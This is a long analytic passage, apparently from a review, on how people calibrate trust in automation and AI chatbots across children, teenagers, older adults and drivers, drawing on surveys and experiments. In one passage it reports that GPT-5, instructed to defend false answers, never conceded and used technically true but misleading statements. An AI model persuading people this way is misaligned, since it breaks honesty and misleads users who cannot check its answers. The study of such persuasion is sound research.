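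People who cannot judge the content have to rely on other cues. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Such cues can mislead, as the length of an explanation did in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Flattery may have a similar effect. Jones and colleagues found that their chatbot was more likely to persuade people when its opening message flattered them, but they did not vary flattery at random, so they could not show that it was the cause.

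A little knowledge of the subject may not be enough to replace these cues. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at the start, but the chatbot persuaded them just as easily. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The result for expertise seems to conflict with the finding that experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions more often than beginners did. But the participants probably had less expertise than those radiologists, as only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced".

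### If errors become rarer

One could reply that newer models make fewer errors, so users have less to notice. The models in the Oxford trial already have stronger successors. Suppose the error rate in the earlier example falls from 5% to 1% and nothing else changes.

| Over 50 uses | 5% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Trainee's chance of noticing at least one | 90% | 36% |
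| Home user's chance of noticing at least one | 22% | 5% |
| Home user's overestimate of accuracy | 4.5 points | 0.9 points |

The reply is right that a more accurate system is better, even if people learn less about its faults by using it. With the better system, the home user receives a fifth as many wrong answers, and the gap between the accuracy they see and the real accuracy shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to 0.9. Someone who trusts a chatbot almost completely is also better calibrated when it is almost always right.

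The home user loses the chance to learn where the remaining errors are. If most of them concern drug doses, an average accuracy of 99% is little comfort to someone asking about a dose, and 95% of home users will have noticed no error of any kind. The trainee's experience also becomes much less informative.

The benefit also depends on people using the better system as they used the old one. If they ask it five times as many questions, they will again receive 2.5 wrong answers on average, with the same 22% chance of noticing at least one. If they begin to ask about chest pain instead of recipes, each error may do more harm. People would naturally make both changes if the system seemed never to fail.

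The errors that remain may also be harder to notice, since developers are likely to fix the glaring ones first. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues provides a hint of this. When told to defend a false answer, GPT-4.5 had sometimes admitted that the participant was right. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, and it used more statements that were technically true but misleading. The models were following instructions, so this may be weak evidence about accidental errors. But if d halved to 5% while e fell to 1%, the home user's chance of noticing an error in 50 uses would be only about 2.5%.

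More accurate models would solve only part of the problem with medical questions. When the models in the Oxford trial had the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but their users still failed to name one about two times in three. The models had more room to improve in advising what to do, where they were right only 56% of the time on their own. A newer model might also ask better questions and so depend less on what the user thinks to mention. Researchers would have to test it with people to find out, because the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them.

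Some users still notice rare errors. If 1,000 home users each had a 5% chance of noticing one, about 50 would. But home users usually have nothing like an airline's incident reports, so the other 950 may never hear about what the 50 saw.

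## Children and teenagers

Experiments only partly support the expectation that children, who know less than adults about most subjects, will miss more of a machine's errors. Most preschoolers stop believing a machine that makes obvious mistakes, and some older children judge it more harshly than adults do. But children also confide in machines and treat them as friends, and they may do so whether or not the machine is usually right.

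### Choosing whom to believe

Developmental psychologists often measure trust with the selective-trust experiment. As *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes it, a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. The two then give different names for something the child has never seen, and the child chooses which name to accept. Many versions also let the child choose whom to ask. From about the age of four, children reliably favour the person who was right before. Their choice strictly measures reliance rather than trust, but the method works with children too young to fill in a questionnaire.

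In *Children Show Selective Trust in Technological Informants* (2013), Danovitch and Alzahabi showed children aged three to five one computer that gave right answers and another that gave wrong ones. The children later relied more on the accurate computer. Li, Liu and colleagues similarly found in *The Epistemic Trust of 3- to 6-Year-Olds in Digital Voice Assistants* (2023) that both children and adults stopped believing a voice assistant that had been inaccurate, although three-year-olds were less sensitive to its past accuracy.

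Some studies have tested whether children would rather learn from an accurate robot than an inaccurate person. In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, five-year-olds preferred to learn new words from the accurate robot, while three-year-olds trusted the robot and the person equally. This held for both Nao, a small humanoid robot, and Cozmo, which does not look human. The five-year-olds also knew that Nao had mechanical insides, so they had not mistaken it for a person. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed videos of a robot and a person to 111 children aged three to six. The children favoured whichever had been right, and leaned towards the robot when both had been right.

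Not every study finds this. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang tested 180 Chinese preschoolers. The children kept track of how accurate voice assistants and robots were, but continued to trust people who were inaccurate. Age may explain some of the disagreement. In *Children’s Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, four-year-olds preferred to ask a person, but by age five a preference for the technological source was growing. The studies also used different devices in different countries, so age is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

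*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* reports that older children were less trusting than younger children and adults, and became even more sceptical after errors. They kept their trust for longer if a robot apologised for its mistake, but an apology from a person did not have this effect. A chatbot that apologises whenever a user corrects it might therefore keep more of a child's trust than its accuracy justifies, though the experiment did not test chatbots.

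These experiments show that young children can learn from a machine's errors, but the errors are unusually easy to notice. A four-year-old knows what a ball is called, so she notices almost every time the machine misnames a familiar object. The inaccurate informant is also wrong every time. At home, a child may ask a chatbot how long a dinosaur lived and have no way to check the answer. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, there is only a 19% chance that four answers will include an error. A child who does very well in the experiment may therefore still trust the chatbot too much.

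### Giving the same wrong answer as a robot

Children may also repeat an error they can see. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) adapted a 1951 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Participants had to say which of three lines matched the length of a target line, and the answer was clear. Three Nao robots, each about 60 cm tall, sat at the same table and answered first. On 12 of the 18 trials, all three gave the same wrong answer. Other participants did the task alone, and some adults did it with three people in place of the robots.

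The 60 adults conformed to people but not to robots. They made more mistakes when the three people gave wrong answers, and 83% of those mistakes matched the group's answer. With the robots, they did about as well as they did alone.

The 43 children, aged seven to nine, scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, according to the University of Plymouth's announcement of the results. Of the wrong answers they gave when the robots were wrong, 74% matched the robots' answer. If the children had picked at random between the two wrong lines, about half would have matched.

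The robots had a moderate effect on children's answers. If the announced scores refer to the 12 trials on which the robots were wrong, the average child made about 1.6 mistakes alone and 3 with the robots, about 2.2 of which copied the robots. Children therefore usually answered correctly even after three robots had agreed on a wrong answer.

Children of this age could do the task when they worked alone, so lack of skill cannot explain the extra mistakes. The children may have wanted to fit in or doubted their own eyes, especially as the experimenter had called the task an "eye test". They may also have deferred to the adult who had introduced the robots. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that such deference would still be a form of influence, since real robots also belong to somebody.

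No children did the task with other children, so the experiment cannot show whether robots influence a child as much as classmates would. It also does not show that adults resist robots in general. In Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer suggests that children, unlike adults, may see such small robots as on their own level. With 20 adults in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Three robots at a table are also very different from one chatbot on a phone, which a child can contradict without anyone hearing.

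### Accuracy and companionship

The line task measured whether children would give the robots' answer, but children can also trust a robot to keep a secret. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes competency trust, the belief that a robot is capable or reliable, from social trust, the belief that it will keep its word. Researchers often measure social trust by whether a child would share a secret with the robot, and many also ask whether the child likes it or would be its friend. Stower and colleagues treat liking and friendship as separate from trust, although the boundary is hard to draw in practice.

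Some experiments now test the two kinds of trust separately. *The Minds That Matter* assigned 48 children to a factual condition, in which they chose between robots' conflicting claims, and another 48 to a social condition. One social question was whether to give away as many cookies as one robot did or as many as another did. No number of cookies is correct, so the choice shows whose example a child follows rather than whose claims the child believes.

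The two kinds of trust influence each other. According to PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, the children in the video experiment by Stower, Kappas and Sommer generally preferred the robot as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell secrets to. This preference was stronger when the robot had been reliable. In *Young Children Treat Robots as Informants* (2016), children were more attentive and receptive to the robot whose non-verbal behaviour was more responsive. A friendly manner can therefore make a machine's information more persuasive even when it is no more accurate.

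The evidence on children's trust in robots is weak overall. Stower and colleagues began with 414 papers and found only 20 studies suitable for their meta-analysis, many of them too small to detect the effects being tested. They found tentative evidence that children put less trust in the competence of more human-like robots. For social trust, the direction of the effect seemed to depend on whether researchers used subjective or objective measures. Only two of the studies of robot errors they discuss measured trust numerically. One found that a robot lost credibility after giving a wrong hint, and the other found no consistent difference between reliable and unreliable robots.

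Trust questionnaires designed for adults are a poor fit for children. In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) point out that these questionnaires often use technical words and assume settings such as aviation or online shopping. They also leave out much of social trust. On the twelve-statement scale by Jian and colleagues, a child who tells a chatbot about being bullied can agree that the chatbot is reliable but cannot record that it feels safe to talk to. Some adult scales include items on whether a robot is sincere or ethical, which are closer to social trust but do not cover comfort.

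Ragone and colleagues wrote a questionnaire for children to answer after using an AI system. It covers how competent and fair the system seems, whether the child understands and controls it, and whether it is comfortable and enjoyable to use. They began with 289 children and ran the final statistical test on 85. The answers fitted a single dimension, and the questionnaire does not score the three topics separately, so it includes social trust but cannot isolate it. A child who believes a chatbot's answers could get the same score as one who enjoys its company.

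### How children judge chatbots

Children may also understand the word "trustworthy" differently from researchers. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, gave 115 learners aged 8 to 18 a tool for building chatbots that let them choose how confident a chatbot sounded and how openly it explained its limits. Those aged 10 to 13 set the confidence higher than those aged 14 to 18. Some deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. Older students associated trust with openness and suitable confidence.

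The younger students' view is closer to Lee and See's definition of trust than it seems, since a chatbot built for pranks does help its maker reach a goal. A high trust rating from a ten-year-old is therefore not proof of overtrust, because the child may know that the answers are wrong. The age comparison is exploratory, with only 24 students in the younger group and 15 in the older one.

The tool also planted errors when a second model classified a student's instructions as vague or inconsistent. It rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong, with nothing on the screen to show this, and stopped once the instructions improved. This lets researchers observe how students respond to plausible mistakes, but it could also teach students that careful instructions prevent errors, even though a commercial chatbot can be wrong however carefully a child words the question.

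There is less direct evidence for chatbots than for robots on whether errors lower children's trust. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners often missed a chatbot's mistakes but adopted fewer wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty. Ragone and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem, that children may give up on an AI tool after a single error even when it is helping them learn.

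Children can better judge whether to trust an AI system when they can check its answers themselves. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) used visual puzzles in which children can see that an AI system has coloured the wrong squares. Children are most likely to need help with unfamiliar subjects, but the paper's review of earlier work notes that they are also more likely to overtrust AI on these subjects, where they have nothing to compare its answers with.

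A national survey suggests that many children do not know how much to doubt AI's answers. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the survey firm SSRS questioned 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Only 35% rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones, while 42% accepted it and the rest didn't know. Children who said they knew a lot about AI were barely more likely to reject it (37%). The question is crude, however, because chatbots do recognise many false statements, and a child who answered "probably true" may only have meant that chatbots are usually right.

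### What teenagers use chatbots for

Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, has published two of the main American surveys. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports another, from the Pew Research Center. The three surveys appear to give conflicting figures for how many young people use AI for personal matters.

| | Companion survey | Pew survey | Common Sense census |
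|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April–May 2025 | September–October 2025 | March 2026 |
| Respondents | 1,060, aged 13–17 | 1,458, aged 13–17 | 1,204, aged 9–17 |
| Systems covered | "AI companions", including general chatbots | Chatbots | Any AI, including search summaries |
| Had used them | Nearly three in four | 64% | 86% (chatbots: 67%) |
| Personal use, as a share of everyone asked | 33%, for social interaction and relationships | 12%, for emotional support or advice | About 32%, to discuss feelings or personal problems |

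Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the survey questions. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that nearly three in four teenagers have used AI companions. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that the survey defined these as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". That definition covers ChatGPT as well as apps made for companionship, such as Replika, so the figure is a poor guide to how many teenagers have an artificial friend.

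The census asked about discussing feelings or personal problems, which is broader than getting emotional support. A child who asks AI how to word an apology to a friend could say yes to the census question but no to one about emotional support. The 32% in the table is converted from the census figure, which is 37% of the children who use AI. Pew's 12% is probably the better estimate for emotional support, though some teenagers may not have wanted to admit to it.

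Most teenagers use chatbots mainly to find information. McClain and colleagues found that 57% had used them to search for information and 54% for schoolwork, while 16% had used them for casual conversation. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. In the census, 57% of the children who used AI had asked it about their health or body, rising to 75% at ages 16 and 17. These older teenagers may find the answers as hard to judge as the adults in the Oxford medical trial did.

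The survey on AI companions also suggests that teenagers can confide in a system whose facts they doubt. *Teens, AI, and the Illusion of Intimacy*, a summary of the results, reports that 50% did not trust the information or advice companions gave, while 23% trusted it quite a bit or completely. Yet Common Sense Media reports that a third had chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation. Social trust could explain that choice, but so could convenience or embarrassment. Whatever the reason, a teenager who values being listened to has little reason to stop using a companion because it gave a wrong answer.

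### What the research cannot show

Most of the experiments described here took place in a single session, often with a machine the child had never used before. They can show how a child chooses between informants in that session, but not whether the preference would last once the robot was no longer new, or whether a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night comes to trust it more. Children in these experiments also usually choose between two informants, while a child alone with a phone may consult only one.

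Ethics rules limit how researchers can study children's and teenagers' trust in machines. Vollmer and colleagues needed permission from the school and from parents, and told the children immediately afterwards that the robots had been trying to "trick" them. This was the right way to treat the children, but it meant the study could not show how long a false belief would have lasted if nobody had corrected it. It would also be wrong to assign distressed fourteen-year-olds to an AI companion that gives bad advice in order to measure the harm.

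Evidence on harm comes largely from surveys, which cannot establish causes. In Common Sense Media's census, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. The organization acknowledges that AI use might make children lonelier, lonely children might turn to AI, or something else might cause both.

Consent also affects who takes part. The Pew survey recruited teenagers through their parents, and teenagers who hide their chatbot use at home may have been reluctant to report it. The meta-analysis of social robots left out studies of children with autism or conditions such as diabetes, and studies of teenagers alone. These exclusions made the remaining studies easier to compare, but the results may not apply to the children most likely to meet a robot in therapy or in hospital.

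### When an adult decides and supervises

Adults usually decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot and whether to believe it. A parent or teacher may decide whether a child uses one, leaving the child to decide whether to believe it, so both people's trust needs to be calibrated. A parent may be right that a chatbot is accurate enough for a fourteen-year-old's homework, but this doesn't help the fourteen-year-old recognise a wrong answer.

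Parents usually know more than their children about health or history, but they may know less about chatbots and seldom see their children use them, so they often cannot correct a chatbot's errors. Common Sense Media reports that 78% of children who use AI do so on their own device. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while only about half of parents said their teenager did. An airline instructor, by contrast, knows the autopilot better than the trainee, watches the trainee use it and can insist on more practice.

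Children also report few problems to adults. In the census, 17% of children who used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult the last time it happened. The question was about unsuitable content, which a child is likely to notice. Factual errors must reach parents even less often, because a child has to recognise an error before reporting it.

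Supervision can still help a great deal, particularly when the adult can tell the child whether the automation was right. A teacher who marks a chatbot's wrong answer to a fractions problem gives the child feedback that most people lack at home. But the child has to connect the mark with the chatbot, and the teacher may not know that the child used one. Of the children surveyed, 73% said their school had told them what they should and should not use AI for in schoolwork, and 51% said it had told them how to judge whether AI's information was accurate. Among those aged 9 to 12, 58% had already used a chatbot, although OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13, and 42% said their school had told them how to judge accuracy.

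An adult can comment on a chatbot's answer about a rash or a quarrel with a friend only if the child mentions it. For questions about their health or body, 73% of children said they would ask a trusted adult first, while 12% would start with a chatbot. Among children who used AI every day, 27% would start with a chatbot. When a child does this, a parent might hear about the problem only after the child has acted on the answer.

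## Older adults

In many laboratory experiments, older adults trust automation more than younger adults do and miss more of its failures. Polls seem to conflict with this, because older people use AI chatbots much less than younger people do and many say they distrust them. Most older adults choose for themselves which systems to use, whereas parents and teachers often decide for children. Older adults also know more than children about subjects such as their own medicines, which might help them catch more errors.

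### Missing failures while still checking

In *Age differences in trust and reliance of a medication management system*, Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005) asked younger and older adults to manage a simulated schedule of medicines. A computer reminded them which medicine to take, when, and how much, but it sometimes missed a dose or gave the wrong amount. Older adults trusted the system more and were less confident in themselves. They also more often skipped medicines when no reminder came and took wrong doses when the reminder was wrong. *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users* (Ho, Kiff and colleagues) reports that these errors were more common when the system was highly reliable, but still frequent when it was right only 67.5% of the time.

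The older participants monitored the system at least as much as the younger ones did. Ho, Kiff and their co-authors attribute this partly to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. To notice a wrong dose, a person has to remember the right one. Someone who keeps forgetting it has to look it up again, so they check more often without catching more errors. Checking also becomes an extra task, and a busy person may find it easier to follow the reminder.

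If this explanation is right, age should matter most when people are busy. Ho and colleagues review flight-simulator experiments in which older adults noticed automation failures about as well as younger ones when they had one or two tasks, but less well when they had three. They conclude that an age difference appears only when workload is high.

The results of McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) fit less well with the claim that older adults follow and depend on automation more, although Pak and colleagues cite the study for it. In the experiments, people did two tasks at once with an aid that was right 70% of the time. A heavier workload made younger adults follow the aid's warnings more, even when this hurt their performance, but did not change how much older adults relied on it.

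*The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults* (Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2016) tested the working memory explanation and found little support for it. Older adults with better working memory performed better when the automation was right. When it was wrong, older adults performed poorly whatever their working memory, although the explanation depends most on a good memory protecting them from the automation's errors.

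Older adults may also be slower to learn how often a machine fails. In a 1980 experiment by Maule and Sanford, one of three machines produced 60% of the faults, another 30% and the third 10%. With practice, only the younger adults checked the worst machine more often. However, when Sanchez, Fisk and Rogers compared aids that were right 80% of the time with aids that were right 60% of the time, the difference in trust ratings was larger for older adults than for younger adults. The evidence that older adults miss failures in demanding tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cannot adjust their trust.

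### Students, cadets and older adults

Few of the studies in Hoff and Bashir's review examined age, and few experiments had compared older adults' trust across several kinds of consumer technology. Pak and colleagues made this comparison with the sixteen written scenarios, including the pacemaker and the rancher's weather radio. The participants were 59 university students, 53 cadets at the US Military Academy and 36 older adults who lived independently. After each scenario, they rated from 1 to 7 whether the character should trust the technology.

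| Average trust rating | Students | Cadets | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 18.8 | 19.5 | 70.5 |
| Reliable devices | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Unreliable devices | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Devices that inform | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Devices that decide or act | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Consumer electronics | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Transport | 5.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Banking | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Health | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

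Students trusted unreliable devices much less than reliable ones. Older adults trusted the two almost equally, and cadets trusted the unreliable devices slightly more, but neither difference was statistically significant. Cognitive decline might explain the older adults' ratings, but it cannot explain the cadets' ratings, because the cadets were about as young as the students.

Older adults and the cadets may have given similar ratings for different reasons. But the task also counts against a purely cognitive explanation of the older adults' ratings. The stories described each failure in plain words, and participants could take as long as they liked, so they didn't have to monitor anything or remember much. A memory problem may explain why someone misses a wrong dose while busy, but it hardly explains why someone would trust a radio after reading that it had given a useless warning.

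Pak and colleagues suggest that military culture teaches cadets to trust authority and teammates, and that cadets may treat automation as a teammate. That fits the cadets' ratings of unreliable devices but not their average of 3.5 for devices that decide or act, the lowest of the three groups. The researchers think the cadets may have encountered such automation in combat training, where mistakes are grave. Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers did not measure either influence.

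### How far to trust the ratings

Participants in this study judged whether a fictional character should trust a device, and did not use a real one themselves. A single failure is also weak evidence about reliability, so an older adult who has owned many imperfect gadgets might reasonably think that the rancher should keep his radio after one false alarm. A trust rating that stays steady after a failure therefore does not necessarily show overtrust.

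Each scenario also involved a different device, so the reliable and unreliable stories differed in more than reliability. This alone cannot explain the differences between groups, because everyone read the same sixteen stories. But it could contribute if, for example, older adults already knew more about pacemakers than students did.

The paper reports 146 participants, but its three groups add up to 148. Two of the 53 cadets were probably missing from the analysis, which would explain the difference and matter little. One test on the cadets has 150 error degrees of freedom, which equals 3(n − 1) for this design, so the test included 51 cadets.

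The averages are more puzzling because each group has one gap of about two points, but in a different place. For students, the gap is between reliable and unreliable devices. For cadets, it is between devices that inform and devices that act. Older adults average about 6.1 for electronics and transport, but 3.9 for banking and health. These may be real differences between the groups, but mislabelled scenarios in the cadets' and older adults' data could produce the same pattern.

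The paper's list of devices puts the pacemaker under lower reliability and the weather radio under higher reliability, the reverse of its description of those two stories. This may be only a printing error, and there is no direct evidence of such a mistake in the data. Still, one study with small groups and an unresolved inconsistency is not enough to show that older adults ignore reliability.

### Why older adults might trust cars more than health devices

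Familiarity can explain only some of the differences between domains. In an earlier survey that Pak and colleagues cite, older adults were most familiar with consumer electronics, followed by banking, transport and health technology. If familiarity produced trust, transport should have ranked third in trust, but it ranked first. Pak and colleagues suggest that people may trust new car technology because they don't know its limits, and that older adults may distrust health devices because they are familiar with the limits of those devices. Either could be true, but an explanation that lets familiarity either raise or lower trust can fit almost any result.

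The severity of an error doesn't explain the pattern either, because older adults gave transport and health their highest and lowest ratings even though a failure in either domain can injure or kill someone.

The wish to stay independent better explains older people's trust in transport automation. Many depend on driving to shop, see friends and reach a doctor, so a system that helps them keep driving may seem worth using even if it sometimes fails. Pak and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Donmez and colleagues, in which older drivers trusted an imperfect system for reducing distraction. Accepting such a system may be sensible if the alternative is to give up driving, but the driver is still exposed to its errors. It may also be hard to distinguish trust in a driving aid from gratitude for it on a questionnaire.

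Pak and colleagues extend this explanation to banking, where they say older adults preferred automation that acts, such as automatic bill payment, to automation that only informs, but their averages imply the opposite. Older adults rated banking technology at 4.0 overall and the informative kind at 4.5, so their average for the kind that acts must have been about 3.5. Independence remains a plausible explanation for cars, but the banking result does not support it.

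A difference between people aged 19 and 70 may also reflect when they were born. Someone who was 70 in 2015 had reached middle age before most homes had an internet connection, which will not be true of people who turn 70 in 2045. To separate the effects of ageing from those of generation, researchers would have to follow people for decades or repeat the same study with later generations.

Scores on the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, which runs from 16 to 80, suggest the age gap can change quickly. Pak and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier study that recruited students from the same university and older adults from the same region.

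| Average complacency score | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 43.4 | 47.3 |
| 2015 | 51.5 | 50.6 |

In 2012, older adults scored about four points higher than students, but by 2015 the gap had disappeared because the students' average had risen more. Ageing cannot explain the change, since the average ages in the two studies were about the same. Pak and colleagues suggest that the public may be growing more complacent as automation spreads. Two small samples of different people are weak evidence of a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that an age difference found in one year is permanent.

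### What older adults say about AI

Older people use chatbots much less than younger people. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large. However, the figures count anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, so they don't measure how much people relied on it.

The University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging (2025) surveyed nearly 3,000 Americans aged 50 and over. About half had used a voice assistant in the past year, but only about a quarter had used a chatbot. Of those surveyed, 54% said they trusted AI-generated content and 46% said they did not. Only about half were confident that they could tell when such content was wrong. The poll did not include younger adults, so it cannot show whether older people trust AI less than younger people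 do. It also combines people in their fifties, many of whom use computers at work, with people in their eighties.

Older adults seem warier of automation when it involves their health. In a 2024 round of the same poll, 74% said they had very little or no trust in health information generated by AI. Changes in the wording or the year may partly explain the difference between the two rounds, but the difference is consistent with the low ratings that older adults gave health devices in the study by Pak and colleagues.

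Older adults' scepticism can also be discerning. In Georgia Tech research on explanations from AI systems, older users responded badly to confidence scores. When a system reported 92% confidence, they wanted to know what the figure was based on. This was a reasonable question, because the score is useful only if answers with that score are right about 92% of the time. Distrusting the number could still be a mistake, because in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged answers more accurately when the wording reflected the model's actual confidence.

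Age itself may not be the cause of low trust. *Measuring Cognitive Workload in Automated Knowledge Work Environments* describes a scenario-based survey in which younger adults viewed automation more favourably than middle-aged and older adults, even though all three groups performed similarly on the task. However, Drug Topics (2026) reports that older and more experienced pharmacists were the most inclined to trust AI. Pharmacists can check a prescription themselves, so trusting an AI tool may be less risky for them than for a retired person asking about a pill. Older pharmacists also tend to have more experience, so the effects of age and skill are hard to separate.

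### Under-use and overtrust in the same age group

Low average trust in a poll is poor evidence that older users are safe from overtrust, because polls include people who have never used a chatbot. Experiments also include people who would never have chosen an aid, since they usually give one to every participant. In an invented example, 60 of 100 younger adults use a chatbot and rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7, while the other 40 rate it at 3, for an average of 4.2. Only 25 of 100 older adults use it, and they rate it at 6 while the rest rate it at 3, for an average of about 3.8. The older adults trust the chatbot less on average, but those who use it trust it more than younger users do.

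People do not always use an automated aid well. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) had 45 younger and 45 older adults search simulated X-ray images of luggage, some of them with an automated aid. The aid caught 90% of the targets but also gave false alarms on 25% of harmless bags. It improved detection only among younger adults. Someone who repeated the aid's answers would have scored about 2.0 on d′, the detection score used with airport screeners, so any older participant who scored lower with the aid could have done better by following it every time.

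The same person can also ignore some good advice and follow some bad advice, as chatbot users did in the Oxford medical trial. Urging that person to trust the aid more might lead them to follow more of the good advice, but they would probably also follow more of the bad advice.

Trust ratings may miss some of this, because older adults' reliance on automation can change even when their trust does not. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on automated decision aids, found an age difference in reliance but not in trust, and linked the difference to perceived workload. Pak (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, found that adding human-like features to a diabetes aid mainly affected younger adults' trust but changed how much both age groups depended on it. An older person could therefore say in a survey that they don't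 trust an aid and still follow its advice when tired or busy.

Researchers could observe older people's reliance on automation at home when Honeywell installed its system in eleven homes for several months in 2003. The system telephoned people who seemed to have forgotten their medicine. One woman complained that it reminded her to take medicine she had taken half an hour earlier. The system hadn't counted the dose because she took it one minute too early. At least one person said that such apparent errors made her distrust the system, but most people still checked its reports daily after several months.

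Several people discovered that they could avoid a reminder call by opening the medicine container on time, even if they had decided not to take the medicine. One of them also relied on the system's record to remember whether she had taken her pill, although it could list a dose she had never taken.

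## Whether everyday users can be trained

Employers can have operators practice handling a system's failures before facing them at work. Car owners and chatbot users mostly teach themselves, and researchers have begun to test whether lessons, practice sessions or warnings could help. The results need careful reading, because a lesson can make people doubt everything a system produces without making them better at telling correct output from incorrect.

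### How owners learn now

Mason, Reyes and colleagues (*Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, 2026) surveyed 3,466 American drivers who had recently driven a car with adaptive cruise control or a system that helps it stay in its lane. Fewer than one in six buyers, whether their car was new or used, said the seller had told them what conditions the systems needed or when they might not work as expected. Almost three-quarters had tried to learn about the adaptive cruise control in their main car, mostly by driving with it or consulting the manual. Owners may therefore consult the manual more often than Casner and Hutchins suppose, though some may only have checked what a button does.

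Buyers of new cars were more confident that they understood the systems than buyers of used cars were. But the two groups did about equally well on a true-or-false test, and both had an incomplete understanding. Drivers in general probably know less than the participants, because the study used paid volunteers and excluded anyone unfamiliar with these systems.

Lubkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Driver trust in and training for advanced driver assistance systems*, found that 75.8% of owners had received some instruction at the dealership. Only about 13% of all owners described it as formal, and the others who received instruction had heard a salesperson's overview. Owners with formal training rated it as more effective, but these ratings don't measure what they learned.

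Better teaching at dealerships would still miss many drivers. Used cars make up about 70% of American passenger car sales, and fewer than half of the used-car buyers surveyed by Mason and colleagues had gone to the manufacturer's dealership. People who rented or borrowed a car seldom heard anything about its systems. IIHS's *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers* therefore suggests that the car's screen could show a short video about each feature, as a phone does after an update.

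Trial and error teaches people to operate a system but can leave serious gaps in their understanding. AAA's (2022) six-month study of new owners lists misconceptions such as the beliefs that adaptive cruise control reacts to stationary objects like construction cones, steers the car, and works in all weather. *Practice Doesn't Equal Perfect* (AutoVision News) reports that AAA compared these 39 drivers with people in an earlier study who had received direct instruction. The comparison favours instruction, but the groups came from separate studies and may have differed in other ways.

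### What Casner and Hutchins would teach

In 2019, Casner and Hutchins proposed minimum training for anyone who drives a partly automated car, including people who rent or borrow one. The training would cover three subjects taken from what airlines teach pilots.

| Subject | Examples of what drivers would learn |
|---|---|
| The automation | What each function does, and how to tell whether it is on, ready or off. Mud can disable the radar, and a mattress on the roof can block the camera. |
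| The driver | Vigilance drops within about 15 to 20 minutes. People overestimate how well they would take over in an emergency. |
| The changed task | The driver remains responsible, and should decide before setting off when to use the automation. Drowsiness is a reason to leave it off. |

Casner and Hutchins explain the last example by arguing that automation further reduces attention when a drowsy driver needs to be more engaged. The example may seem odd because a tired driver might expect a machine to steer more reliably than they can.

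Casner and Hutchins base their case for training on the history of aviation. Airlines first added pages to the manuals, which grew from 342 pages for a 1970 Boeing 727 to about 2,700 for a modern Airbus A320. Advanced autopilots spread to about half of the fleet between 1983 and 1996 without lowering the crash rate. The rate reached its present low level only around the time airlines began teaching pilots how people and automation work together. Casner and Hutchins credit the training because they see few other changes to cockpits, rules or the supply of pilots in those years. The timing is suggestive, but maintenance and air traffic control may also have improved, and no airline withheld the training from a comparison group.

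They also want courses to teach general concepts, not only the buttons of one model. In some cars, steering can switch lane centring off. A driver who knows this has a reason to check the display after swerving around a pothole in a borrowed car. Each manufacturer would then depend partly on its competitors, since a person who borrows one company's car may have learned on another's.

### Who would take the course, and would it help?

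A dealer cannot make a customer attend a course. A government could add the subject to the driving test, but this would reach only new drivers, because people who already hold a licence do not normally have to take another test. In the RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020), Steve Gooding, the director of the British motoring research charity, accepts that drivers can learn to take over safely but says "the challenge is going to be in making that training happen."

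People may accept training if it comes with the car. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), researchers asked people to drive a new electric car along a 107-mile route, with optional lessons available in the car. Among those offered short interactive lessons at set points along the road, more than 80% completed most or all of them. However, the drivers knew they were in a study, and the researchers had picked a quiet route. The researchers also didn't measure whether the lessons worked, only whether people took them.

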